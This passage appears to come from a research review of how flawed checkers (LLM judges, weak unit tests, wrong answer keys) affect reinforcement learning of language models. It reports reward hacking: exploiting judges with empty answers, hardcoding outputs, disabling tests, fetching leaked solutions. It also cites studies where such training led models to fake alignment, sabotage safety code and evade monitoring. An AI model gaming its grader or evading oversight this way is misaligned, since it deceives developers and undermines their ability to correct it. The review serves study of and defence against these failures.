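To fine-tune the DeepSeek judge, Huang and colleagues had it assess a larger model's answers to 1,000 problems and kept the responses in which its verdict matched GPT-4o's. This produced about 20,000 training examples. Fine-tuning improved the judge's precision and helped it recover more correct answers, but it improved the hybrid only slightly. On DeepScaleR, the share of correct answers that the hybrid accepted rose from 96.8% to 97.3%.

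After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's estimate of the true reward did not. That estimate then fell steeply, and so did the benchmark scores. The 55.6 in the table does not reflect this drop because it comes from the run's best checkpoint.

The same judge failed on the other two training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards had diverged by step 400, and the best score was 55.5, three points lower than with the rules. On WebInstruct-Verified, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best GPQA-Diamond score was 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

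The policy had mostly learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only an opening brace. The judge filled in the missing number from the reference, treated the answer as the set {0.3}, and concluded that a set containing one number is equivalent to the number.

The fine-tuning examples came from a capable model's attempts to solve problems, so they probably contained little or no nonsense. Such examples can make a judge more accurate on real attempts without teaching it to reject an answer with no content.

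The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the judges' prompts also differed. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, while the untrained judge's prompt included only the reference answer and the policy's answer. This difference may have contributed to the result, since Zhao and colleagues had found that a judge accepted fewer empty answers when they removed the question.

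### Do judges that output only a verdict resist exploitation?

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of answer that contained no solution, such as symbols, random text and bare assertions that the answer was correct. The table shows the average share of these answers that some of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Writes reasoning first? | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judge, fine-tuned | Yes | 18.8% |
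| DeepSeek judge, untrained | Yes | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes | 12.0% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.4% |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.1% |

They also trained the policy with a hybrid that used xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate at every reported checkpoint up to step 550. The policy reached 21.7 on AIME 2024, slightly above the 20.4 from the best earlier hybrid.

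Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges for training and suggest two reasons why these judges are more robust. A misleading answer can steer a generative judge's reasoning, but a discriminative judge produces no reasoning. Training only on verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" may also teach a judge to ignore superficial features of the text.

The evidence for this is weak. Both discriminative judges are xVerify models, so their robustness could come from xVerify's training data rather than the output format. Only one training run used a discriminative judge, with one policy model, and its only reported benchmark is AIME 2024. The score moved between 16.2 and 21.7 over the last 250 steps, so a lead of 1.3 points means little.

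The results for generative judges don't fit the explanation well either. The policy exploited only one of the three that Huang and colleagues used in training. Like the exploited judge, General-Verifier is a fine-tuned generative judge, but the policy did not exploit it when training on any of the three sets. In the test, General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of the random strings, compared with 10.6% for the exploited judge. The policy also did not exploit the untrained DeepSeek judge, which accepted 20.8% of the random strings and 23.6% of the lone symbols.

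Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untrained judge's faults. Another possible reason is that writing a lone symbol earned too little reward. In the xVerify run, the policy's average reward was already 0.43 at step 50. If a judge accepts a lone symbol about a quarter of the time, writing one will usually earn less than an honest attempt. It will earn more only on problems that the policy almost never solves. But the exploited judge accepted lone symbols only slightly more often (29.5%), so this doesn't explain why that judge failed on all three training sets.

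A judge that outputs only a verdict can still be exploited. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run replied with just YES or NO, yet it rewarded answers with no content. A better way to test the explanation would be to fine-tune one base model on the same verdicts, once with written reasoning and once without, and then train several policies against each version.

### The type of answer decides

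*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a March 2026 paper from Meta and two universities, shows how much the choice of checker depends on the training problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets, using three checkers on each. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, mostly with short numerical answers. The Principia Collection has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The checkers were Math-Verify, the 1.5-billion-parameter General-Verifier and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives the average score on eight tests. The untrained model scored 13.3.

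| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, the rules did nearly as well as the best judge. Most of the difference came from questions with complicated answers. GPT-OSS-120B led Math-Verify by 3.3 points on PrincipiaBench, the researchers' benchmark of such questions, but by only about one point on AIME 2024 and half a point on AIME 2025.

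On the Principia Collection, Math-Verify often failed to recognize correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is −4ni and the model wrote −4in, with a different typesetting command for the imaginary unit. Training with Math-Verify lowered the policy's score on AIME 2024 from 12.5 to 5.5, while training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised it to 22.7.

GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage on this dataset because it was comparing the policy's answers with its own. It had also written the problems and chosen the reference answers by majority vote among eight attempts. But AIME is a human-written exam, so the gain there can't come from a preference for GPT-OSS-120B's answers.

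Training with General-Verifier as the judge left the policy worse than before, with a score of 0.4 on AIME 2024. General-Verifier had agreed with human labels on 82.7% of 168 difficult answers, compared with 95.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers therefore conclude that even a slightly imperfect judge can do serious harm.

The type of error may matter more than the overall accuracy. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct answers in that set. Their precision implies that General-Verifier accepted about 14 of the 93 wrong answers and GPT-OSS-120B only 2, giving General-Verifier a false-positive rate of 15% and a J of nearly 0.8. If its errors were random, a policy trained with it should still have improved. Instead, the policy's score fell below its starting point, which suggests that it had learned to trigger a systematic error. The paper can't confirm this because it doesn't compare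 the training reward with a true reward.

Math-Verify agreed with the human labels on only 6% of the same 168 answers. The researchers kept only answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, so one of the two had to be wrong each time. The result means that o3 is nearly always right when they disagree, but the 6% is a poor guide to how often the rules are wrong in general.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on either 3,000 problems that Math-Verify could check or 3,000 that it could not, and compared Math-Verify with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Before training, the model averaged 35.2 on five math competitions.

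| Checker | Problems that rules can check | Problems that rules cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| 32B judge | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The rules were bound to do badly on the second set because of how the researchers selected it. The more useful result is that the choice of checker changed which problems were worth training on. A developer using Math-Verify would conclude that the easily checked problems are better for training, while one using the judge would conclude the opposite.

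Training the judge also helped in one case in this experiment. The policy scored 41.2 on the second set with the original judge and 43.2 with the judge fine-tuned on 18,774 labelled examples. Unlike Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, this one learned from answers written by the same model it would later grade, and it was about 19 times the size of that model. Either difference could have made it harder to exploit. The judge writes out its reasoning, so the result is further evidence that generative judges can work in training, even after fine-tuning.

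### Does a more accurate checker train a better model?

It seems obvious that a more accurate checker should produce a better model, but the argument depends on three premises.

A checker's accuracy on a benchmark often doesn't reflect its accuracy on the training problems, because benchmarks mix types of answer that a particular training set may not contain. Yan and colleagues tested checkers on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, divided equally among four types. Math-Verify was right on 85.6% of the numerical answers and 75.6% of the mathematical expressions, but only 55.0% of the multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of the text answers. A checker that rejected everything would score 50%. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, scored at least 87% on every type. It beat Math-Verify by 25 points on average, but by less than 10 on numerical answers.

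The xVerify judges show the same pattern. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model judged 97.3% of answers correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. On the mathematics questions alone, the figures were 96.2% and 86.7%, so about two thirds of the lead disappears when a training run uses only mathematics.

Chen and colleagues also used xVerify as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. Performance improved by 18.4% over the untrained model, a larger gain than with Math-Verify. The 18.4% doesn't measure the benefit of xVerify's greater accuracy, because training with Math-Verify would also have improved the model.

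The argument also assumes that fewer checker errors give the policy a more useful learning signal, which is broadly right provided that the better checker doesn't replace many false negatives with false positives. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five checkers, and the judges that had done best on their benchmark, Qwen3-4B (92.0% accuracy) and GPT-OSS-20B (94.8%), produced clear gains. They report that weak judges can make the policy worse. One judge in the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, was right on only 61.0% of the benchmark answers. The results are single training curves, so they show the general direction but not how much each point of accuracy improves the policy. There is also little to gain when the original checker makes few errors, as Math-Verify does on DeepScaleR.

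The most serious mistake is to assume that the checker will stay equally accurate while the policy changes. The collapse with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge showed that its accuracy can fall.

Yan and colleagues also compared checkers in an experiment where no model could learn to exploit them, because the solutions were written in advance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 64 solutions to each problem in two training sets, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on the solutions each checker marked correct. The solutions selected by GPT-OSS-20B produced a better model on all three benchmarks than those selected by Llama-3.1-8B, which was 73% accurate as a judge.

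## Training on weak unit tests

Unit tests that accept wrong programs sometimes do almost no damage in training, but they can also teach a model to cheat on nearly every task. In an experiment by Zhang, a model trained with weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower than one trained with much stronger tests. But in one *Countdown-Code* run by Khalifa and colleagues, the trained model cheated in 96% of its attempts.

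### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang's July 2026 experiment compared the original tests for the MBPP Python exercises, about three per exercise, with the roughly 105 per exercise that an extended version, MBPP+, adds. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises with GRPO, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in one version of the training and the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds. Each version ran five times, for 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data.

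During training, 58.8% of the model's programs earned a reward under the original, weaker tests and 50.4% did under the extra tests, a difference of 8.37 points. Zhang used extra tests to grade the two resulting policies on 292 new exercises, and the policy trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The higher training reward under the original tests therefore came from easier grading and had little to do with programming ability.

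Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the result was well within that limit. But the limit was generous, because the two policies improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper bound in Zhang's analysis, would be about a third of the overall improvement.

### What the weak tests rewarded

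About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of the programs that failed were correct, because the extra tests have faults too. One exercise is to find the longest run of capital letters in a text. Its reference solution contains a bug, and 48 of the 102 extra tests have incorrect expected answers.

Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 programs under written rules, which excluded failures caused by a faulty test, an invalid input, a convention that the exercise didn't state, or a time limit. Real bugs remained in 47.6% of the programs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the failures are concentrated on relatively few exercises. Earlier versions of the audit gave 69% and then 60%, and the figure fell as Zhang excluded more failures that were not the model's fault.

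Only about 7% of the rewarded programs therefore had confirmed bugs. The weak tests were more accurate overall than one would expect from the 8.37-point difference, although on some exercises most of the programs they accepted were wrong.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The share of false positives with real bugs was 45.4% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 62.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama figure is the least reliable of the three because Zhang audited that model's programs least thoroughly.

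### Did training select errors or teach them?

False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang concludes that training mostly selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

Samples taken from the models before training support this. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted well where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On exercises where the samples had exposed a weakness, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

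Zhang also looked at 11 exercises with persistent errors. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those from training. On the exercise with the largest persistent error, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

GRPO gives all accepted programs in a group the same advantage, so it does little to favor false positives over correct programs when a group contains both. It favors false positives more strongly when every accepted program in the group is wrong. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, so training could sometimes reinforce the errors.

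Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per model and test set, to test whether the errors would grow later. They did not. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the experiment could probably have detected an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker, because the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a total increase of about four points.

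### How small the experiment was

Zhang's runs involved little training for their number of steps. The 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of all the programs from the five runs, so the total was about 32,000 programs, or 16 per step. With groups of eight, each step covered only two exercises. A 400-step run therefore used 6,400 programs and visited each exercise about three times. By comparison, Huang and colleagues' experiments with hybrid checkers used 8,192 answers per step.

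The number of visits to each exercise matters because a weak test suite rewards wrong programs that are specific to that exercise. In three visits, the policy has little chance to learn which wrong programs pass, and even the 800-step runs visited each exercise only about six times.

The average could also hide damage on certain kinds of exercise. Zhang separately examined 47 new MBPP exercises whose original tests were weak. Of the policies trained with weak tests, the Qwen policy did 1.60 points worse on these exercises and the DeepSeek policy did 1.39 points better. Neither difference is reliable evidence of an effect.

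### Weak and faulty tests on competition problems

Weak tests seem to have done much more harm in a larger training run. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that could already reason well. Their usual training set had 8,520 competition programming problems, with tests designed to cover difficult edge cases. For comparison, they mixed in problems with weaker tests from public collections. Midway through training, accuracy on the evaluation problems suddenly dropped.

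Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to write programs that ignore edge cases, or that try every possibility and so run too slowly on large inputs. Both kinds of program earn reward by passing weak tests, but they fail the stronger tests used in the evaluation.

Another run added problems whose tests could not be verified or whose official solution failed the tests. Accuracy levelled off early. The paper's explanation is that false negatives make the policy abandon correct algorithms, which it then can't use on similar problems. This could happen only if the tests accepted some programs and rejected others, because the policy learns nothing from a group of programs that all receive the same reward.

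Chen and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than Zhang's. They changed the problems along with the tests, so the added problems may have harmed training for reasons unrelated to the tests. They also reported only accuracy curves and did not check what kinds of programs the policy had started to write. Still, the results are a reason not to apply Zhang's finding to larger models and harder problems.

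### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff and colleagues did two training runs on puzzles about trains. The runs differed only in whether the checker accepted a list of the eastbound trains in place of a rule, so they are better evidence that a weak checker can cause a model to cheat.

Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps with each checker. With the ordinary checker, which accepted lists, the training reward and the stricter reward began to diverge at about step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

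Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. For some of these models, the table shows how many of the hardest 250 puzzles they solved with a real rule, and how many of their answers to all 1,000 were accepted only by the ordinary checker.

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
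| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Most of the shortcuts were on the harder puzzles. Some were plain lists, and others were lists disguised as rules. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to solve more puzzles but also to take more shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts by the models they believed were trained without RLVR, but they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B was trained with RLVR and took none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

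### Cheating learned from examples

The *Countdown-Code* models that began to cheat only after fine-tuning had learned to do so from o4-mini's examples. When o4-mini couldn't find a correct solution, it sometimes cheated. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the test, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples contained cheating.

The proportion of cheating examples mattered more than their number. With about 190 cheating examples in the full set, Llama-3.2-3B later cheated less than 20% of the time. With 100 in a set of only 2,000, its cheating rate eventually reached about 80%. Raising the proportion from 5% to 10% or 20% made this model start cheating sooner but had little effect on the final rate. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same increase also raised the final rate, from about 19% to roughly 50%.

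The examples also seem to have affected how the models cheated. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests, then used another model to find programs that stored the expected answers. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These rates are approximate because the detecting model's agreement with human labels was only moderate to good.

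Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Reducing the reward for cheating also helped, without making the model worse at solving puzzles. Instructions not to change the tests reduced cheating, but the strictest version also cut the share of puzzles solved to zero.

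Developers may be able to limit the effect of bad examples they can't remove. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. A policy trained only on the test result quickly learned to cheat. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations mostly prevented this, and the policy solved almost as many puzzles as one trained with an exact checker. The method depends on having mostly good demonstrations.

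### Faults found during a large training run

Experiments with deliberately weakened tests and small puzzles do not show how common such faults are in practice. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe the faults they found while training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems and trading simulations. Zarov and colleagues checked the environments before training, then examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days during the run. They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

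The table shows how many repositories needed a fix for each main kind of fault. Some needed fixes for more than one kind.

| Fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Feedback revealed the reference answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
| The agents could find the solution in their environment or online | 14 |
| A program passed its work to an existing tool | 15 |
| A program stored the expected outputs | 2 |
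| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the reward | 16 |
| The reward favoured activity, or paid as much for doing nothing | 11 |
| The grading was wrong or the task was impossible | 34 |
| A model judge failed to return a usable grade | 11 |
| The environment blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 |
| Technical failures ended the session | 49 |

Fixing one fault often led the agents to exploit another. In one environment, Zarov and colleagues removed the project history that contained the solution. In a later check, the agents had downloaded the solution from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

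Solutions that store expected outputs can score far higher than honest ones. In a task to build a compiler, the graders slightly altered the test programs to catch solutions that had memorized the results. The agents found a way to recognize the altered programs, and their solution scored 1,247, while the best honest one scored 289. More thorough alterations stopped this solution from working, but Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated test programs the only complete fix.

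Trivial answers were a problem wherever most tests had the same expected result. In one environment, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Some repaired graders now base the reward on J, so a program that always gives the same verdict earns zero.

The audits also found false negatives. When a technical failure gives a session a score of zero, training treats the zero as a real result. Zarov and colleagues warn that such failures depend on what the agents do, so they can teach the policy to avoid useful behaviour. Some of the new safeguards also caused false negatives by blocking legitimate programs.

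The figures count repairs and don't measure how often the agents cheated or how much each fault affected the final model. The paper includes no training run with the faults left in for comparison. But many of the faults first showed up in the agents' behaviour, even though Zarov and colleagues had reviewed the environments beforehand.

### Cheating beyond the training tasks

Learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned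 to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the most affected models framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials of three others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent the wider misbehaviour by first training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but failed. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model trained on 80 production environments with known weaknesses. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring to obtain rewards, but it behaved well when there was no clear grader.

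Cheating on tests is also common in finished models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reports that modern agents often store test answers or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes despite instructions not to. Khalifa and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. The highest cheating rate among leading models was 76%. The rate should be lower on ordinary tasks, which a model can also pass honestly.

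### What separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones?

Access to the tests partly explains why models learn to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues' models could edit the test file, and many faults in the Avalon-M1 environments showed agents answers they should not have seen. But Helff and colleagues' model learned to exploit its checker without being able to alter it. Preventing access therefore removes some ways to cheat, but models can still exploit a weak test.

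A stronger model is better at finding shortcuts but has less need for them, which may explain why the evidence looks contradictory. GPT-5 nano took far more shortcuts than GPT-5, while GPT-5 mini took more when it had more time to reason. The risk may be greatest when a model can find a shortcut but can't solve the task, as when o4-mini cheated on puzzles it had failed to solve. Zhang's models were small and may not have been able to work out what the tests didn't check.

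The length of training could matter too, but the number of steps is a poor way to compare it because steps vary in size. Cheating rose sharply within 100 steps in *Countdown-Code* and after about 250 in the train puzzles, so 400 steps can be enough. But Chen and colleagues used 128 problems per step and at least eight programs per problem, so seven of their steps produced more programs than one of Zhang's entire runs.

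MBPP exercises usually need only a short function. Longer tasks probably make the problem worse, because a long program has more parts that the tests can miss. In SpecBench, a study of coding agents that Zhang cites, the gap between passing the tests and meeting the real requirements grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's result conflicts with *Countdown-Code* because only some errors work the same way on every task. This explanation also fits the other two training experiments. Listing the trains works on every train puzzle, and if Chen and colleagues are right about their policy, ignoring edge cases earned rewards on many of the weakly tested problems.

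None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so they can't show which factor matters most. The most useful next experiment would repeat Zhang's comparison with a larger model and many more programs per step, using the same competition problems with weak and strong tests.

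## Wrong answer keys and rewards that carry no information

Wrong reference answers have done much more harm in some experiments than in others. In one study, training on wrong references lowered a model's accuracy by about nine points. In another, accuracy fell little when up to 30% of the references were wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with rewards decided by coin flips. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers used different wrong answers and because one family of models improves on MATH-500 under almost any reward.

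### What a wrong reference does to one problem

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 144, but the reference is 142. A perfect comparison rejects every correct answer, so the false-negative rate on this problem is 100%. The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that happen to be 142. Therefore

$$J = 1 - f - 1 = -f$$

J is zero if the policy never writes 142 and negative if it does. A better parser won't help, because the error is in the answer key, not the comparison.

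Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three answer 144, three answer 142 and two answer something else. The three wrong answers that match the reference get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five, including the correct ones, get −0.77. If the reference were a random number such as 617, no rollout would match it and every advantage would be zero. A random wrong reference therefore usually provides no training signal, but one that matches a mistake the model often makes reinforces that mistake.

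Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these inactive and active noisy labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, varying the share of wrong reference answers. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers it had generated during training. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 24.8.

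| Share of references that are wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of the references were wrong, only 80 problems still had correct ones. The model gained 11.4 points from those problems when the wrong references were inactive, but ended up below its starting point when they were active. When 30% to 70% of the references were wrong, results with the two kinds of wrong reference differed by less than two points.

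### Wrong references that the model already prefers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a dataset in which every reference answer was supposed to be wrong. To build it, Shao and colleagues had collected Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer to each problem in DeepScaleR, kept the problems on which that answer was marked wrong, and used those answers as the references.

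Zhu and Kang read 20 of the supposedly wrong reference answers and found that eight were correct. Checker errors had let these answers into an experiment on wrong rewards. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and for others the comparison had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the references with these lists using Math-Verify, and had GPT-5 judge the ones that still looked wrong. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems.

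The true share may be higher than 16.4%, because at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct references only about 1% of the time. But Zhu and Kang checked a final sample of 100 of GPT-5's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using groups of 16 and three passes over the data. With every reference wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, 8.5 points lower on the AMC competitions and 10.0 points lower on AIME, although the AIME gap is only six of 60 problems. The gap on MATH-500 was 5.0 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so the hidden correct references probably made wrong references look less harmful there. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

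A model trained only on wrong reference answers still scored slightly higher than the untrained model when given one attempt per problem. It probably learned to format its answers correctly, since rewarding any response that contained a boxed answer led to scores 1.2 to 5.6 points higher than training on wrong references. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong references scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

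The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. A developer who compared the two datasets by training reward would have chosen the one with wrong references.

Zhu and Kang also trained a model with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references. It scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, which is surprising if random references mostly remove the reward. Rare chance matches may explain the drop. A single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, even though the matching answer is almost always wrong, and an optimizer such as Adam could turn these rare signals into large updates. Yang and colleagues used inactive references, which the policy could hardly ever match, and saw no such drop.

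### Why the usual remedies failed

Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to standard GRPO with half of the reference answers wrong. Some changed the clipping, others discarded groups with identical rewards, and others tried to remove bias from the updates. None beat GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which received the true error rate. It assumes that errors are random, but those caused by wrong references aren't. J is 1 on every problem with a correct reference (if the comparison is perfect) and zero or negative on every problem with a wrong one, so a correction based on one error rate can't fit both.

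Naturally occurring errors in reference answers did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which models translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). They corrected these by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a test set whose errors had also been fixed. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment, because human annotators had made the mistakes and the result held for several model families.

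### A study that found little harm up to 30%

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also took wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes. They sampled 96 answers to each selected problem and replaced the reference with the most frequent wrong one. When up to 30% of references were wrong, most results stayed close to those from training without these replacements. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong references. Llama models got worse in those subjects once 50% of references were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

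| | Zhu and Kang (mathematics) | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training problems | 12,769 | 2,048 in most runs |
| Passes over the data | 3 | about 15 |
| Problems chosen | The model's most common answer is wrong | The model solves 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Wrong reference | The model's most common answer | The model's most common wrong answer |
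| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty | None | Weak (0.001) |
| Score | One answer per problem, without random sampling | Average of 16 sampled answers |

The choice of problems probably matters most. In Zhu and Kang's data, each wrong reference was the model's most common answer. Rahman and colleagues spread their problems evenly across difficulty levels, so on many the correct answer was more common than any wrong one. If the model solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, its most common wrong answer makes up only about 6% of its answers, and many groups of eight answers will not contain it.

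The training rewards support this explanation. They were much higher with wrong references in Zhu and Kang's experiment, but Rahman and colleagues generally saw them fall as the share of wrong references grew. The exception was Llama's reward on mathematics, which hardly changed. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was memorizing whatever answers it was given.

The two studies also describe losses differently. Zhu and Kang count any gap from clean training as damage, including 1.5 points at 10%. Rahman and colleagues might call a gap of that size "close" to clean training. When they report that Qwen keeps its gains at 70%, they mean it still outperforms the untrained model, not that it matches clean training. The measurements therefore don't really conflict, but Zhu and Kang argue that no level of wrong references is safe, while Rahman and colleagues call the method robust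 to moderate errors.

With 70% of 2,048 reference answers wrong, Rahman and colleagues' mathematics training set still had about 614 correct ones. Their results are also less surprising because, in a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from only eight training problems, before its training reward levelled off.

The starting model can matter as much as the reference answers. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. They trained Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. This version improved in reinforcement learning when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

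### Replacing suspicious references during training

Yang and colleagues propose a repair called Online Label Refinement. It uses the fact that training on problems with correct references also helps the policy solve problems with wrong ones. Early in their runs, the accuracy of the policy's most common answer rose at about the same rate on both kinds of problem. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong references fell behind.

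The method first trains normally for a few passes over the data. After that, it replaces a problem's reference with the policy's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of rollouts that give the most common answer has been rising from pass to pass.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has come first most often in earlier passes.

If either condition fails, the method keeps the original reference. With half of the references wrong, it raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the errors were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. More than 90% of the answers it selected in the active case were correct. When 90% of the references had active errors, the score rose only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the same as the untrained model's 24.8.

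Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong reference answer. This assumption fails in Zhu and Kang's data, where the wrong reference is the answer the model gives most often. Online Label Refinement would probably keep such a reference. On a similar problem with a correct reference, it might replace that reference with the model's mistake.

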